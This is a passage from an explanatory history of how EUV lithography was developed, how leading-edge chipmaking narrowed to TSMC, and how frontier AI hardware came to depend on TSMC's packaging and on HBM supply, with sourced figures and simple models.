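By then the American program had nearly ended. The Department of Energy was cutting its budget and withdrew its funding just as the work was getting more expensive. Intel paid to keep the researchers together for a while, and in 1997 set up a company, EUV LLC, to fund them properly. Motorola and AMD were also members, and Micron, Infineon and IBM joined later. The members committed $250 million to three national laboratories and covered all their EUV costs. Livermore worked mainly on mirrors, Sandia on the light source and on assembling the system, and Lawrence Berkeley on measurement. Gwyn and Wurm (2008) report in *EUV LLC* that the members planned three years of work and later extended it to six.

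In return, the members received the commercial rights to the laboratories' inventions, along with the work of more than a hundred researchers. Much of the researchers' knowledge came from missile defense, spy satellites and the Hubble Space Telescope, according to *Extreme Lithography* (Diefendorff, 2000), which appeared when Intel publicly backed EUV.

The chipmakers also needed a company that could turn the research into a machine for sale. SVG, the only established equipment maker to join at the start, had about 5% of the market, and Intel doubted that it could deliver. Nikon and Canon were the obvious choices on ability, but American chip companies had been fighting Japanese competitors for more than a decade. At the announcement, the first reporter to question the energy secretary asked how he would keep the program from helping the Japanese. The agreement with the laboratories required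 that the results benefit American manufacturing, and Nikon and Canon were never admitted to the program.

ASML was also foreign, but it was Dutch, and both the Americans and the Japanese regarded the Netherlands as neutral. Intel lobbied for ASML, which joined in 1999 on three conditions: it would build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share the results of the European research program it had started with Zeiss the year before. VerWey thinks the promise about parts guaranteed that the machines would later fall under US export controls. Hacker writes that nobody enforced the promise. Either way, the machines contain important American parts, because ASML later chose a light source from San Diego.

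ASML bought SVG two years later and became the only lithography company in the consortium. The consortium's former head later regretted that the United States had shut out the Japanese, because this prevented real competition in EUV machines. His view deserves weight because he had no obvious reason to play down the program's success.

Nikon could still work on EUV after its exclusion. The Japanese government funded its own program from 1998, which exchanged results with EUV LLC from 2001. Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to commit Nikon to EUV. The exclusion probably hurt Nikon less than its decision to also develop electron projection, which it dropped only in 2005. ASML had also worked on electron projection, through a joint venture with the equipment maker Applied Materials, but it closed the venture in early 2001, arguing that the technology was slower and would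 last for fewer generations of chips. Nikon also spent years on 157 nm lithography, which ASML left earlier.

### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. A nozzle fires 50,000 droplets a second, each about 30 micrometers across, into a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, which gives a second, much stronger pulse a larger target. The second pulse turns the tin into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma is about 40 times as hot as the sun's surface and gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Earlier designs used a single pulse, which converted less of the laser's energy into useful light. The engineers also had to limit flying tin, which coats the mirror that collects the light and gradually makes it less reflective.

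Air absorbs EUV light, so the light's whole path from tin to wafer must be in a vacuum. Many ordinary materials can't be used there because they release gases that contaminate the mirrors.

The mirrors consist of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects only a little light, but the reflections add up if they leave the mirror in step. Light that goes one pair of layers deeper before turning back travels an extra distance of twice the pair's thickness, and this has to equal one wavelength. The thickness of a pair is therefore

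13.5 nm / 2 ≈ 6.8 nm

or a few dozen atoms. Even a perfect stack reflects only about 70% of the light. If the beam reflects from ten surfaces on its way from the source to the wafer, counting the mask, the share that arrives is

0.7^10 ≈ 2.8%

A 250-watt source then delivers at most 7 watts to the wafer, and two more mirrors would cut this to 3.5. EUV designers therefore have to make a few mirrors almost perfect, whereas designers of ordinary lenses can add elements to correct an image.

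That task required better measurement as well as better polishing, because opticians can't correct an error they can't measure. Around 1990 the best aspherical mirrors were accurate to about 8 nm, but EUV needed 0.5 nm or better. Tinsley, which had worked on the corrective optics for Hubble, delivered a pair of mirrors to Kinoshita in 1993 with errors of 1.5 and 1.8 nm. Gary Sommargren of Livermore then found a better reference for measuring mirrors, the nearly perfect spherical wave that comes out of the end of a thin glass fiber. By 2000 Tinsley's process was accurate to 0.3 nm. Zeiss, which supplies all the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, has since improved on this so much that one of its mirrors, enlarged to the size of Germany, would have bumps only millimeters high.

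The mask is also a mirror, with a pattern of absorbing material on top of its reflecting layers. This pattern is four times larger than the one on the chip, and the last set of mirrors, between the mask and the wafer, shrinks the image to size while the mask and wafer move in sync beneath the beam. A tiny flaw buried in the reflecting layers shows up in every copy the machine prints, so mask makers had to learn to produce almost flawless layers and to find the few defects that remained.

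### Thirteen years late

Nearly everyone who forecast a date for EUV was wrong by a decade or more.

| When | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Industry roadmap: some new lithography technology needed | 2005 |
| About 1999 | EUV LLC: a machine ready for a fab | 2004 |
| Early in ASML's program | Jos Benschop, who led it: volume production | 2006 |
| 2005 | Industry roadmap: production at the 32 nm node | 2009 |
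| Outcome | First products with EUV-made chips on sale | 2019 |

The light source caused much of the delay. Kinoshita wrote that sources produced about 10 watts in 2005, while the machines needed 115 watts to print 100 wafers an hour. He hoped that a more sensitive coating on the wafer might lower the requirement to about 30 watts. Instead the requirement rose, and the source that finally satisfied chipmakers produced 250 watts, 25 times the 2005 level rather than the planned 11 times. That was enough to print 125 wafers an hour, or 2 watts per hourly wafer, compared with 1.15 in the 2005 plan. One likely reason, which Kinoshita had already noted, is that coatings that need little light tend to print lines with rough edges, so engineers printing finer lines are pushed toward coatings that need more.

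That same year several researchers declared EUV "headed for failure," and one conference speaker predicted that nobody would print a wafer with it at a profit. DARPA ended its lithography program after spending about $1 billion over 14 years. ASML shipped two prototypes in 2006, one to IMEC and one to a research college in Albany, New York, but they were slow and often broke down. The first preproduction machine went to Samsung in 2010. Companies had quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001, and by 2010 the price was $120 million. Customers complained in public that ASML's light source fell far short of what the company had promised.

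ASML's competitors, Canon and Nikon, both gave up on EUV. Canon left in 2009, and VerWey dates Nikon's exit to 2011, although Nikon still reported slow progress on EUV in its 2013 annual report. *Focus: The ASML Way*, as quoted by steve.blog (2026), attributes their withdrawal to a lack of money rather than ability. The financial crisis had hurt both companies, while ASML could fund its research with revenue from the two thirds of the lithography market it already held.

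### The customers buy in

Even ASML ran short of cash, and in 2012 it sold 23% of its shares to its three largest customers, who also agreed to fund research over five years. Intel committed about $4 billion (€3.3 billion) in all and received 15%. TSMC took 5% and Samsung 3%, for around $1 billion each. According to the book, Samsung joined only at the last moment. It had reason to wait, because ASML would sell working EUV machines to everyone, so each chipmaker stood to gain if the other two paid. Asking all three at once made it harder for any of them to wait.

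ASML then bought Cymer, the San Diego company that was developing its light source, for about $2.5 billion. Intel had put $20 million into Cymer during an earlier downturn to keep it going. ASML had worked with possible suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States before choosing Cymer's design, and by 2012 it had no good alternative. Owning Cymer let ASML spend as much on the light source as it needed to. ASML's research budget passed $1 billion a year by 2015, more than double its 2010 level.

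TSMC pushed hardest for results. It had begun making chips for Apple in 2014 and needed better machines to keep up with Apple's demands. Engineers from TSMC and ASML worked as one team toward a target of sustaining 500 wafers a day for a month. That averages only 21 an hour, which indicates how unreliable the early machines were. The engineers redesigned the droplet generator to make droplets about half the size, which gave the same amount of EUV light and left less tin on the mirror.

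The turning point came in 2016, when the machines met customers' productivity requirements, according to *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, an interview from TRUMPF, the German company that makes the laser. Chipmakers began ordering in batches that year. In 2019, Samsung's Galaxy Note10 became the first commercial product with EUV-made chips, and TSMC's customers followed within months. Intel, which had funded EUV since 1992, only started using it in production in 2023.

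ASML now assembles about 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers and makes only about 15% of the machine itself. Most of these suppliers are replaceable, but a few are not. ASML acquired 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary in 2016, according to Winston, and TRUMPF's vice chairman has called his company and ASML "virtually merged." Very few people have some of the necessary knowledge. *Focus* describes two workers who could wind and solder the nearly invisible wires around the tin nozzle, a part that regularly clogs and needs replacing. ASML's monopoly therefore includes several smaller monopolies, and losing Zeiss's mirrors or Cymer's source would stop production of new machines, just as losing ASML's own factory would.

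### How close EUV came to failing

This history can be read as a series of narrow escapes. Brinkman happened to call Hawryluk, Intel took over the funding when the US government stopped paying, the government let ASML join, and three customers bought shares when money ran low. Experts ranked EUV fourth in 1997, and after Nikon gave up, only ASML was left to make it work. On this reading, the industry would not have EUV if Intel had been more cautious or Cymer's team had been slower.

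But the escapes look less lucky given that Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which helped pay for EUV, needed finer chips to stay in business. They had large profits and were bound to notice if work on the only promising machine ran out of money. Researchers in Japan and the United States had also developed the idea independently in the 1980s, so it did not depend on Kinoshita, Hawryluk or any other single inventor. Hacker cites estimates that the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014, before anyone had sold a chip made with it, which suggests that companies thought the alternative was worse.

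The industry also spent heavily on X-ray lithography and 157 nm light, but both failed, partly because engineers kept finding cheaper methods. Potter quotes a joke among engineers that the end of optical lithography is six or seven years away and always will be. By about 2010, immersion machines could still print finer chips with multiple patterning, but at a growing cost. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV light and nine with EUV. At 5 nm, doing without EUV might take as many as 100 steps. Each new node gave chipmakers more reason to keep paying for EUV, and no other replacement was close to ready.

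EUV was therefore most at risk early on. In 1996, it was one of four candidate technologies, and most of the researchers were in the United States. The Japanese and European consortia started only after Intel had formed EUV LLC. If Intel had let the American teams break up, EUV would probably have been delayed by several years. It would then have depended on smaller programs in Japan and Europe until multiple patterning became difficult enough that chipmakers would pay for a larger one. A failure to raise money in 2012 would have been less serious, because the same three customers had strong reasons to return with a better offer. Cymer's engineers might not have reached 250 watts, but their customers kept paying even though the engineers missed their deadlines by many years. Overall, it seems much more likely than not that chipmakers would still have had EUV by the mid-2020s if these events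 had gone differently.

It was far less certain that ASML would be the company to build it. In 1988 only Philips had both the money and a reason to save ASML, and one board member's vote of confidence seems to have decided the matter. Without ASML, Intel would have had to rely on SVG or persuade Washington to accept Nikon. If Nikon had joined EUV LLC in 1997 and abandoned 157 nm and electron projection as early as ASML did, it could well have beaten ASML. Nikon and Canon led the market in the mid-1990s, Nikon built its own optics, and several companies in Japan were working on light sources.

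EUV was likely to have a single supplier, whichever company won. At the end of 2021, chipmakers had 127 of ASML's latest EUV machines in use. At $120 million each, these would have cost about $15 billion, less than the industry had spent on EUV by 2014. If two companies had split those sales, each would have needed nearly the full research budget for half the revenue, and their customers would have had to finance both. Chipmakers might have done this to have a second supplier, as they often do with cheaper equipment. By 2012, though, Nikon had stopped serious work on EUV, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested in ASML, the only company that still had a machine to show them.

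## How leading-edge manufacture narrowed to TSMC, 2009–2020

At the start of the century, about 25 companies were competing to make leading-edge logic chips, which compute rather than store data. By 2020 only Intel, TSMC and Samsung remained, the three chipmakers that had bought shares in ASML in 2012.

### Counting the companies that were left

For each node, Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted the chipmakers that in 2019 could make chips at that node or a finer one, or were planning to. The totals include companies from countries that don't have their own column.

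| Node | Mass production from | All chipmakers | US | Japan | Taiwan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 72 | 18 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
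| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is a snapshot from 2019, so it doesn't show how many companies competed at each node when that node was new. It includes companies that reached 90 nm ten years late but omits those that had already closed. It also covers memory makers and a few research fabs, and Intel's 5 nm process was still only a plan. The data come from SEMI, an industry association. The OECD warns that SEMI records one feature size per fab, often the finest, but this distorts capacity estimates more than a count of companies.

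*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) counts 25 companies with leading-edge logic fabs in 2002–2003 and four in 2014–2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. The companies that dropped out include Hitachi, Toshiba, Fujitsu, Texas Instruments and IBM, according to WikiChip's *Technology Node*.

Companies that left the leading edge rarely went out of business. A node costs several billion dollars to develop, so companies keep old ones running for as long as they can, as *Too cheap to matter* (2026) explains. Fabs still make chips on a 350 nm process from 1995. A company that stopped at 65 nm could keep earning money from its existing fabs for years and buy its most advanced chips from a foundry, which gave the foundry more volume.

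### How many companies a market can carry

The cost of a leading-edge fab rose 11% a year over 25 years, according to Thompson and Spanuth, and 13% a year with the cost of developing the process included. The chip market grew only 5% a year. If every company must recover the same fixed cost, the number that can survive is at most

n = M / F

where M is the money left in the whole market after running costs and F is the fixed cost per company.

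Suppose that customers spend $60 billion on a node's chips over its lifetime, and that half of this goes to running costs. The remaining $30 billion is enough for five companies if each has to recover $6 billion. At the growth rates above, the number of companies falls as follows.

| Years later | Fixed cost per company (F) | Money to cover it (M) | Companies the market can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
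| 0 | $6.0 billion | $30.0 billion | 5 |
| 4 | $9.8 billion | $36.5 billion | 3 |
| 8 | $16.0 billion | $44.3 billion | 2 |
| 12 | $26.0 billion | $53.9 billion | 2 |
| 16 | $42.4 billion | $65.5 billion | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the survivors share the market equally, which they seldom do. After eight years, a company needs 36% of the market to break even. If the leader has 70%, the second company collects $13.3 billion against a cost of $16 billion and has to leave, even though the market could have supported two companies with equal shares.

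Rising costs don't explain the whole decline, however. Between 2003 and 2015, fixed costs grew about 4.3-fold (13% a year), while the market grew 1.8-fold. If the market could support 25 companies in 2003, it should still have supported about ten in 2015, but only four were left. Perhaps 25 was already more than the market could support, or the leaders had advantages beyond their size. Thompson and Spanuth also extended the trend and found room for only one company by some point between 2026 and 2032. They offered this as a reason the trend had to break, and so far the number has not fallen to one. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* still lists three companies.

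Besides size, a leading foundry has the advantage of experience. Engineers find the causes of defects by running wafers and examining the failures, so a fab with more orders usually improves faster. In the simple yield model, a leader with 0.1 defects per square centimeter has yields of 90% on a 1 cm² phone chip and 45% on an 8 cm² AI accelerator. A follower still at 0.5 has yields of 61% and 2%, so each working phone chip costs it about 50% more. The follower can still sell phone chips at a thin margin, but it has practically no business in large dies. Because small dies yield better when defects are common, foundries also like to start a new node with phone chips, which they can sell while they learn.

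Experience loses some of its value when the next node changes the process, so at every node the followers had another chance to catch up and the leader could fail.

### Chang returns

Chang had handed the chief executive's job to Rick Tsai in 2005 and stayed on as chairman. When orders collapsed in the financial crisis, Tsai cut staff. In June 2009 Chang, then 77, returned as chief executive and offered the dismissed workers their jobs back. TSMC's capital spending rose from $2.7 billion in 2009 to $5.9 billion in 2010, about 44% of that year's revenue. Chang expected smartphones to need far more advanced chips than the industry was preparing to make. He also brought Shang-Yi Chiang, who had led the copper work at 130 nm, out of retirement to run research.

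The money would have been wasted if the next node had failed. At 28 nm, foundries were changing the materials used for the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off, and for the insulator beneath the gate. Samsung, GlobalFoundries and IBM formed the new gate before the hottest stages of production, which saved space but risked heat damage to the materials. TSMC formed it afterward, as Intel already did. TSMC says that in 2011 it became the first foundry to offer a general-purpose 28 nm process, and it had little competition there for more than a year. Its rivals adopted TSMC's sequence at the following node, which suggests that TSMC had made the better choice. By 2014 TSMC was "far and away the world's largest foundry" (Jones 2014, *The Leading Edge Foundry Landscape*).

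### Apple chooses a foundry

Intel had the first chance at the smartphone business. Its chief executive, Paul Otellini, recalled in 2013 that Apple had wanted a chip for the original iPhone at a price below Intel's forecast cost. He said that the forecast was wrong and that the volume was 100 times what anyone had expected (AppleInsider, *Intel chips could have powered first iPhone, CEO Otellini says*). He was unsure whether to call the outcome "not winning it or passing on it" (Engadget, 2013).

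This was probably not the moment Intel lost its lead in the industry. As Stratechery's *Paul Otellini's Intel* argues, the chip was almost certainly an XScale, from a line based on designs by the British company ARM. Intel sold most of that business in 2006. By 2010 Apple was putting chips of its own design in iPhones, so to keep the orders Intel would have had to become a foundry for a customer's ARM chips, and it had little interest in doing that at the time.

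Samsung got the business instead, and made the iPhone's main processors through 2013. It also became Apple's largest competitor in phones, and Apple sued it in 2011 for copying the iPhone. Small chip design firms in the 1980s had also depended on rivals to make their chips, but Apple was big enough to pay for an alternative. Jeff Williams, then a senior Apple executive, later recalled that talks with TSMC began over dinner at Chang's home in 2010, and that TSMC invested $9 billion and got a fab running in 11 months, with 6,000 people working around the clock. Chang has said that Apple broke off the talks for two months to consider Intel, and that Tim Cook then told him Intel did not know how to be a foundry.

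TSMC's first iPhone processors shipped in 2014, but in 2015 Apple split production of the next one between TSMC's 16 nm process and Samsung's 14 nm process. Samsung had caught up quickly with the help of Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research manager whom a Taiwanese court barred from working for Samsung until the end of that year. From 2016 TSMC made all of Apple's iPhone processors, helped by a thinner package that Samsung could not yet match.

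Besides revenue, the Apple contract gave TSMC a way to improve each new process. Apple wanted a better chip every September, in huge numbers, and would pay for the newest node while yields were still poor. Its orders filled the fab during the months when engineers had the most to learn, and other customers then got a process that already worked.

### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel was still ahead of every foundry in 2014, though it had begun to miss its dates.

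| Intel process | Original plan | Later plans | Products in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | End of 2013 | Early 2014 | Late 2014 to early 2015 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | Late 2017, then late 2018, then 2019 | Second half of 2019 |
| 7 nm (later renamed Intel 4) | 2021 | Late 2022 or early 2023 | December 2023 |

Intel did ship one 10 nm laptop processor in 2018, but in small numbers and with its graphics switched off. Intel's processes were also meant to be more advanced than their names in the table suggest, since its 10 nm is roughly equivalent to TSMC's or Samsung's 7 nm (Wong and Plummer 2023). TSMC's 7 nm chips reached customers in 2018. Intel would have been about two years ahead on its original schedule, but it ended up a year behind.

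The main cause was the size of the step Intel attempted. It wanted to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as at 14 nm, when a new node normally aims for about twice as many. TSMC took smaller steps. SemiWiki's *The 2016 Leading Edge Semiconductor Landscape* reports that TSMC planned a 2.1-fold gain at 10 nm, with trial production in late 2016, and a further 1.63-fold gain at 7 nm a year later. Together these come to a 3.4-fold gain, more than Intel was attempting, but TSMC's engineers could fix the problems of the first step before taking the second.

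Intel's target led to three difficult changes at once. The first was to set its finest metal lines 36 nm apart. Doubling an immersion machine's lines once only gets them to 40 nm, so Intel had to double them twice. TSMC's 7 nm process stopped at 40 nm. In 2018 Brian Krzanich, who had succeeded Otellini as chief executive, blamed multiple patterning for the delay and said that some features took up to five or six rounds of patterning. Intel also replaced copper with cobalt in the thinnest wires and placed electrical contacts directly over the transistor gates, where a slight error can cause a short circuit. Intel has never published how much each change contributed to the delay, so outsiders can't rank them with confidence.

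Intel's mistake was to choose dimensions that immersion machines could barely print, and to keep them as the delays accumulated. Many accounts blame its decision to do without EUV, but that can't be the whole explanation, since no chipmaker had EUV ready for production in 2016 and TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use it either. Intel's slowness to adopt EUV did more harm later, when TSMC and Samsung were already gaining experience with it. An analyst at SemiWiki warned that the "aggressive scaling" behind the earlier delays could also delay Intel's 7 nm process, and Intel announced a delay to that process in July 2020.

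Intel had enough money to develop new nodes. It spent more than $12 billion a year on research, several times as much as TSMC, and its revenue grew from $55 billion in 2015 to $78 billion in 2020. Strong sales of 14 nm chips may even have reduced the pressure to change course. But rising costs contributed indirectly to Intel's difficulties. Its fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to over 100% in a decade, according to Thompson and Spanuth, and it released new nodes less often. Because the wait between nodes was longer, its engineers tried to achieve more with each one.

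### GlobalFoundries stops and Samsung stumbles

GlobalFoundries began in 2009 as AMD's former factories, with money from the government of Abu Dhabi, and took over IBM's chip business in 2015. Its own 14 nm process had failed, so it licensed Samsung's. In 2016 it planned to develop its next process, 7 nm, itself (Shen 2016, *Globalfoundries unveils plan for 7nm FinFET manufacturing*). In a later statement carried by TechPowerUp, it described the work as "on track," with several customer designs due in 2018. In March 2018, *Leading Edge Logic Landscape 2018* (Jones 2018) still listed GlobalFoundries among four leading-edge producers.

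On August 27, 2018, GlobalFoundries put its 7 nm process on hold indefinitely (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Its chief executive, Tom Caulfield, said that fewer customers were designing for the newest nodes and that the company would focus on improving its 14 nm and 12 nm processes. AMD announced the same day that it was moving its future processors to TSMC's 7 nm process (McLellan, *And Then There Were Three*, 2018).

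The company had an obvious interest in presenting its defeat as a strategic choice, but its reasoning is consistent with the finances. It would have had to build 7 nm capacity for a few customers, the largest of which was already placing some 7 nm products with TSMC. Abu Dhabi could have afforded to continue, but it had been covering losses for nine years and would have faced a larger bill at 5 nm.

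TSMC was then the only dedicated foundry at 7 nm. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* gives an idea of what that was worth. TSMC's revenue per wafer rose 13% from 2014 to 2019, while it fell 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC, China's largest foundry.

Samsung was the remaining alternative to TSMC for companies that needed a foundry, and it could pay for its fabs with profits from memory chips. It used EUV from the start at 7 nm. TSMC started 7 nm production with immersion machines, added EUV for a few layers a year later, and used it widely only at 5 nm. By the time Samsung's EUV-made chips went on sale, TSMC had been selling 7 nm chips for about a year and had signed up most of the large customers.

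Samsung won important orders in 2020, including Nvidia's gaming chips and Qualcomm's best phone processor. Poor yields are the usual explanation for why it later lost business to TSMC, but the evidence is weak because neither company publishes its yields. In early 2022 Korean newspapers reported that only about 35% of the 4 nm chips Samsung made for Qualcomm worked, compared with about 70% at TSMC. The exact numbers may be wrong, but Qualcomm moved an improved version of that chip to TSMC within months, which is hard to explain if Samsung's process was working well.

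### Costs, mistakes and the case of memory chips

CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) attributes the consolidation to technical difficulty, high costs and economies of scale. This seems right for the fall from 25 companies to a handful. More than 20 companies left, in several countries and under very different managers, so bad management probably doesn't explain all the exits. It is much less clear that the same forces made it inevitable that one company would end up so far ahead of the others.

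Memory chips are a good test because their manufacturers also need enormous fabs and benefit from experience. The number of manufacturers fell, as it did in logic. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 and was then bought by Micron. But three large suppliers remain: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026).

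Leading-edge logic and high-bandwidth memory each have three producers, but logic is more concentrated because TSMC has most of the market. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would have the same index. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts high-bandwidth memory at 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 equal-sized companies. TSMC's share of advanced logic was around 90% in 2025, which alone contributes about 8,100 to the index, so that market is equivalent to at most about 1.2.

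The likely reason is that ordinary memory chips follow common standards. A computer maker can buy from whichever supplier has stock, so a supplier that falls a year behind can still sell its chips, though at a lower profit. A logic customer designs its chips for one foundry's process and must commit years ahead. A foundry that falls a year behind can therefore lose a customer's whole generation of products, along with the manufacturing experience it would have gained from making them. Fixed costs alone favor a few companies, but designing chips for a specific process makes it more likely that one foundry will dominate.

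Rivals' management errors only partly explain why TSMC won. TSMC already had about half of the foundry market in 2009, and it made several good decisions. Intel's failure at 10 nm affected that market less than its fame suggests, because Intel sold very little capacity to outsiders. If the process had arrived on time, Intel would have kept its lead in PC and server processors and AMD would have struggled more to compete, but Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm would still have needed a foundry. Intel might have attracted some of them if it had been two years ahead, but only if it had also learned to serve customers who competed with it.

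In 2009, TSMC had perhaps a three-in-four chance of being the largest leading-edge foundry in 2020. Its chance of being nearly the only one was probably below one in three, because that also required GlobalFoundries to drop out, Samsung to disappoint its customers and Intel to lose its lead. Samsung came closest to preventing that outcome. It had the money and a working process, and as late as 2015 it had a share of Apple's orders, so the most likely alternative was a market divided between Taiwan and South Korea.

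## How frontier AI came to depend on TSMC and its suppliers, 2012–2026

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their success persuaded much of the field that graphics chips were the right hardware for AI. TSMC had made the chips in those cards, as it had made most of Nvidia's chips since the late 1990s. AI researchers therefore came to depend on TSMC indirectly, by choosing Nvidia.

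Google and Amazon also went to TSMC when they began designing accelerators of their own.

| TSMC process | Nvidia | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 12 nm | P100 (2016), V100 (2017) | TPU v2 (2017), v3 (2018) | |
| 7 nm | A100 (2020) | TPU v4 (2021) | Trainium (2022) |
| 5 nm family | H100 (2022), B200 (2024) | TPU v6 (2024) | Trainium2 (2024) |
| 3 nm family | Rubin (2026) | TPU v7 (2025) | Trainium3 (2025) |

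Accelerators used to reach each node two or three years after Apple's phone chips, by which time yields were good enough for very large dies. That order is starting to change. According to SemiAnalysis' *Apple-TSMC*, TSMC designed its coming A16 process for servers and AI, and phone makers will skip it.

### The year Nvidia used Samsung

In 2020 Nvidia split its Ampere generation of chips between two foundries. TSMC made the A100 for data centers on its 7 nm process, while Samsung made most of the GeForce 30 gaming chips on a process it called 8 nm. Press reports at the time attributed the choice of Samsung to its lower price and a shortage of 7 nm capacity at TSMC.

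The largest gaming die Samsung made for Nvidia measured 628 mm², so Samsung could evidently make big chips in quantity, although Nvidia sold many of them with faulty blocks switched off. Nvidia also used the die in a few data-center cards, such as the A40. But the die had only about 45 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 66 million on the TSMC-made A100. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. Nvidia returned to TSMC for its next gaming chips in 2022.

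Nvidia's engineers therefore knew how to design for both foundries in 2020, and Samsung could probably have made an AI accelerator for them too, with some loss of performance. But the A100 also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor, whereas gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board. By then TSMC had been packaging processors and HBM together for Nvidia for four years.

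### CoWoS before AI

TSMC began developing CoWoS soon after Chang's return in 2009. The first CoWoS customer was Xilinx, an early fabless company whose chips buyers can reconfigure. Xilinx wanted a bigger chip than a new process could reliably produce, so in 2011 it shipped one made of four slices of 28 nm silicon, mounted side by side on a silicon base called an interposer.

The simple yield model shows why Xilinx would pay for this. With 0.5 defects per square centimeter, only 5% of 6 cm² dies would work, compared with 47% of slices a quarter of that size. TSMC could test the slices and mount only the good ones. Most customers found the interposer too expensive, and TSMC developed a cheaper package for phones that didn't use one.

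HBM gave CoWoS a bigger market. Each stack of HBM originally exchanged data with the processor over 1,024 wires, and the newest generation uses 2,048. An ordinary circuit board can't fit so many wires in so little space, but a silicon interposer can, because manufacturers print its wires much as they print those on a chip. AMD sold the first graphics card with HBM in 2015, using interposers from UMC and assembly by ASE, another Taiwanese company. TSMC was not the only company capable of this work, but Nvidia chose CoWoS for the P100 in 2016, and Google and AMD eventually used it too.

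When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, CoWoS was a proven method, but TSMC had built only enough capacity for a small market. By Epoch AI's estimates, capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

AI needs more than the number of wafers suggests, because the packages are also growing. TSMC now produces interposers 5.5 times as large as the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and it plans to offer 14 times that area in 2028, with room for 20 stacks of HBM (周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*). By area alone, a 300 mm wafer can hold at most 14 interposers of the present size or five of the planned size.

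### Which component was scarce in 2025

Epoch AI's study of chip components compares how much the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used with how much the world produced. It covers 3–5 nm logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The researchers estimated supply mostly by working backward from financial reports. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At an assumed $20,000 each, that comes to about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90% of the market, the world made about 445,000. The same method gives a world total of about 3.8 million wafers at 3–5 nm for 2025.

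To estimate demand, they started from chip sales, added chips that were unfinished or unsold, and calculated how many wafers these had required:

logic wafers = chips / (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a wafer holds enough dies for 30 two-die GPUs, 60% of the dies work, and 95% of the packages succeed. A million GPUs would then need about 58,000 wafers, or 1.5% of the world's output in 2025.

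Epoch AI first estimated that the four designers accounted for over 90% of CoWoS and HBM but about 12% of advanced logic. A fuller quarterly version of the model, which assumes a shorter delay between making the logic and selling the chip, produced slightly lower shares.

| Component | Share used by the four designers | Share used by Nvidia alone | Cost to the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 3–5 nm | about 10% | 7.4% | $7.0 billion |
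| CoWoS | about 87% | 58.5% | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | about 90% | 69.3% | $31.5 billion |

How much AI could grow at other buyers' expense depended on these shares. To double their chip supply, the four designers would have needed another 12% of the world's advanced logic, on Epoch's first estimate. Other buyers, such as Apple and Qualcomm, would have had to give up about one wafer in seven, and AI companies could have paid them to do so. But AI companies could not have doubled their supply of HBM or CoWoS at any price, because hardly anyone else was using them.

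Packaging was the tightest step at first, and memory took its place during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% in early 2025, but only 83–86% after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. These quarterly changes are better evidence of a shortage than a high share alone, since CoWoS has few uses outside AI.

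Epoch's totals for Nvidia and AMD are probably roughly right, since they are close to those of bank analysts and trade publications. Its figures for single quarters are less certain because they depend on guesses about when each company used its parts. Epoch assumed the often quoted figure of 90% for TSMC's share of advanced wafers, with a range of 85–95%. It took the figure from analysts, who may have included 7 nm capacity.

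### The shortage spreads to wafers

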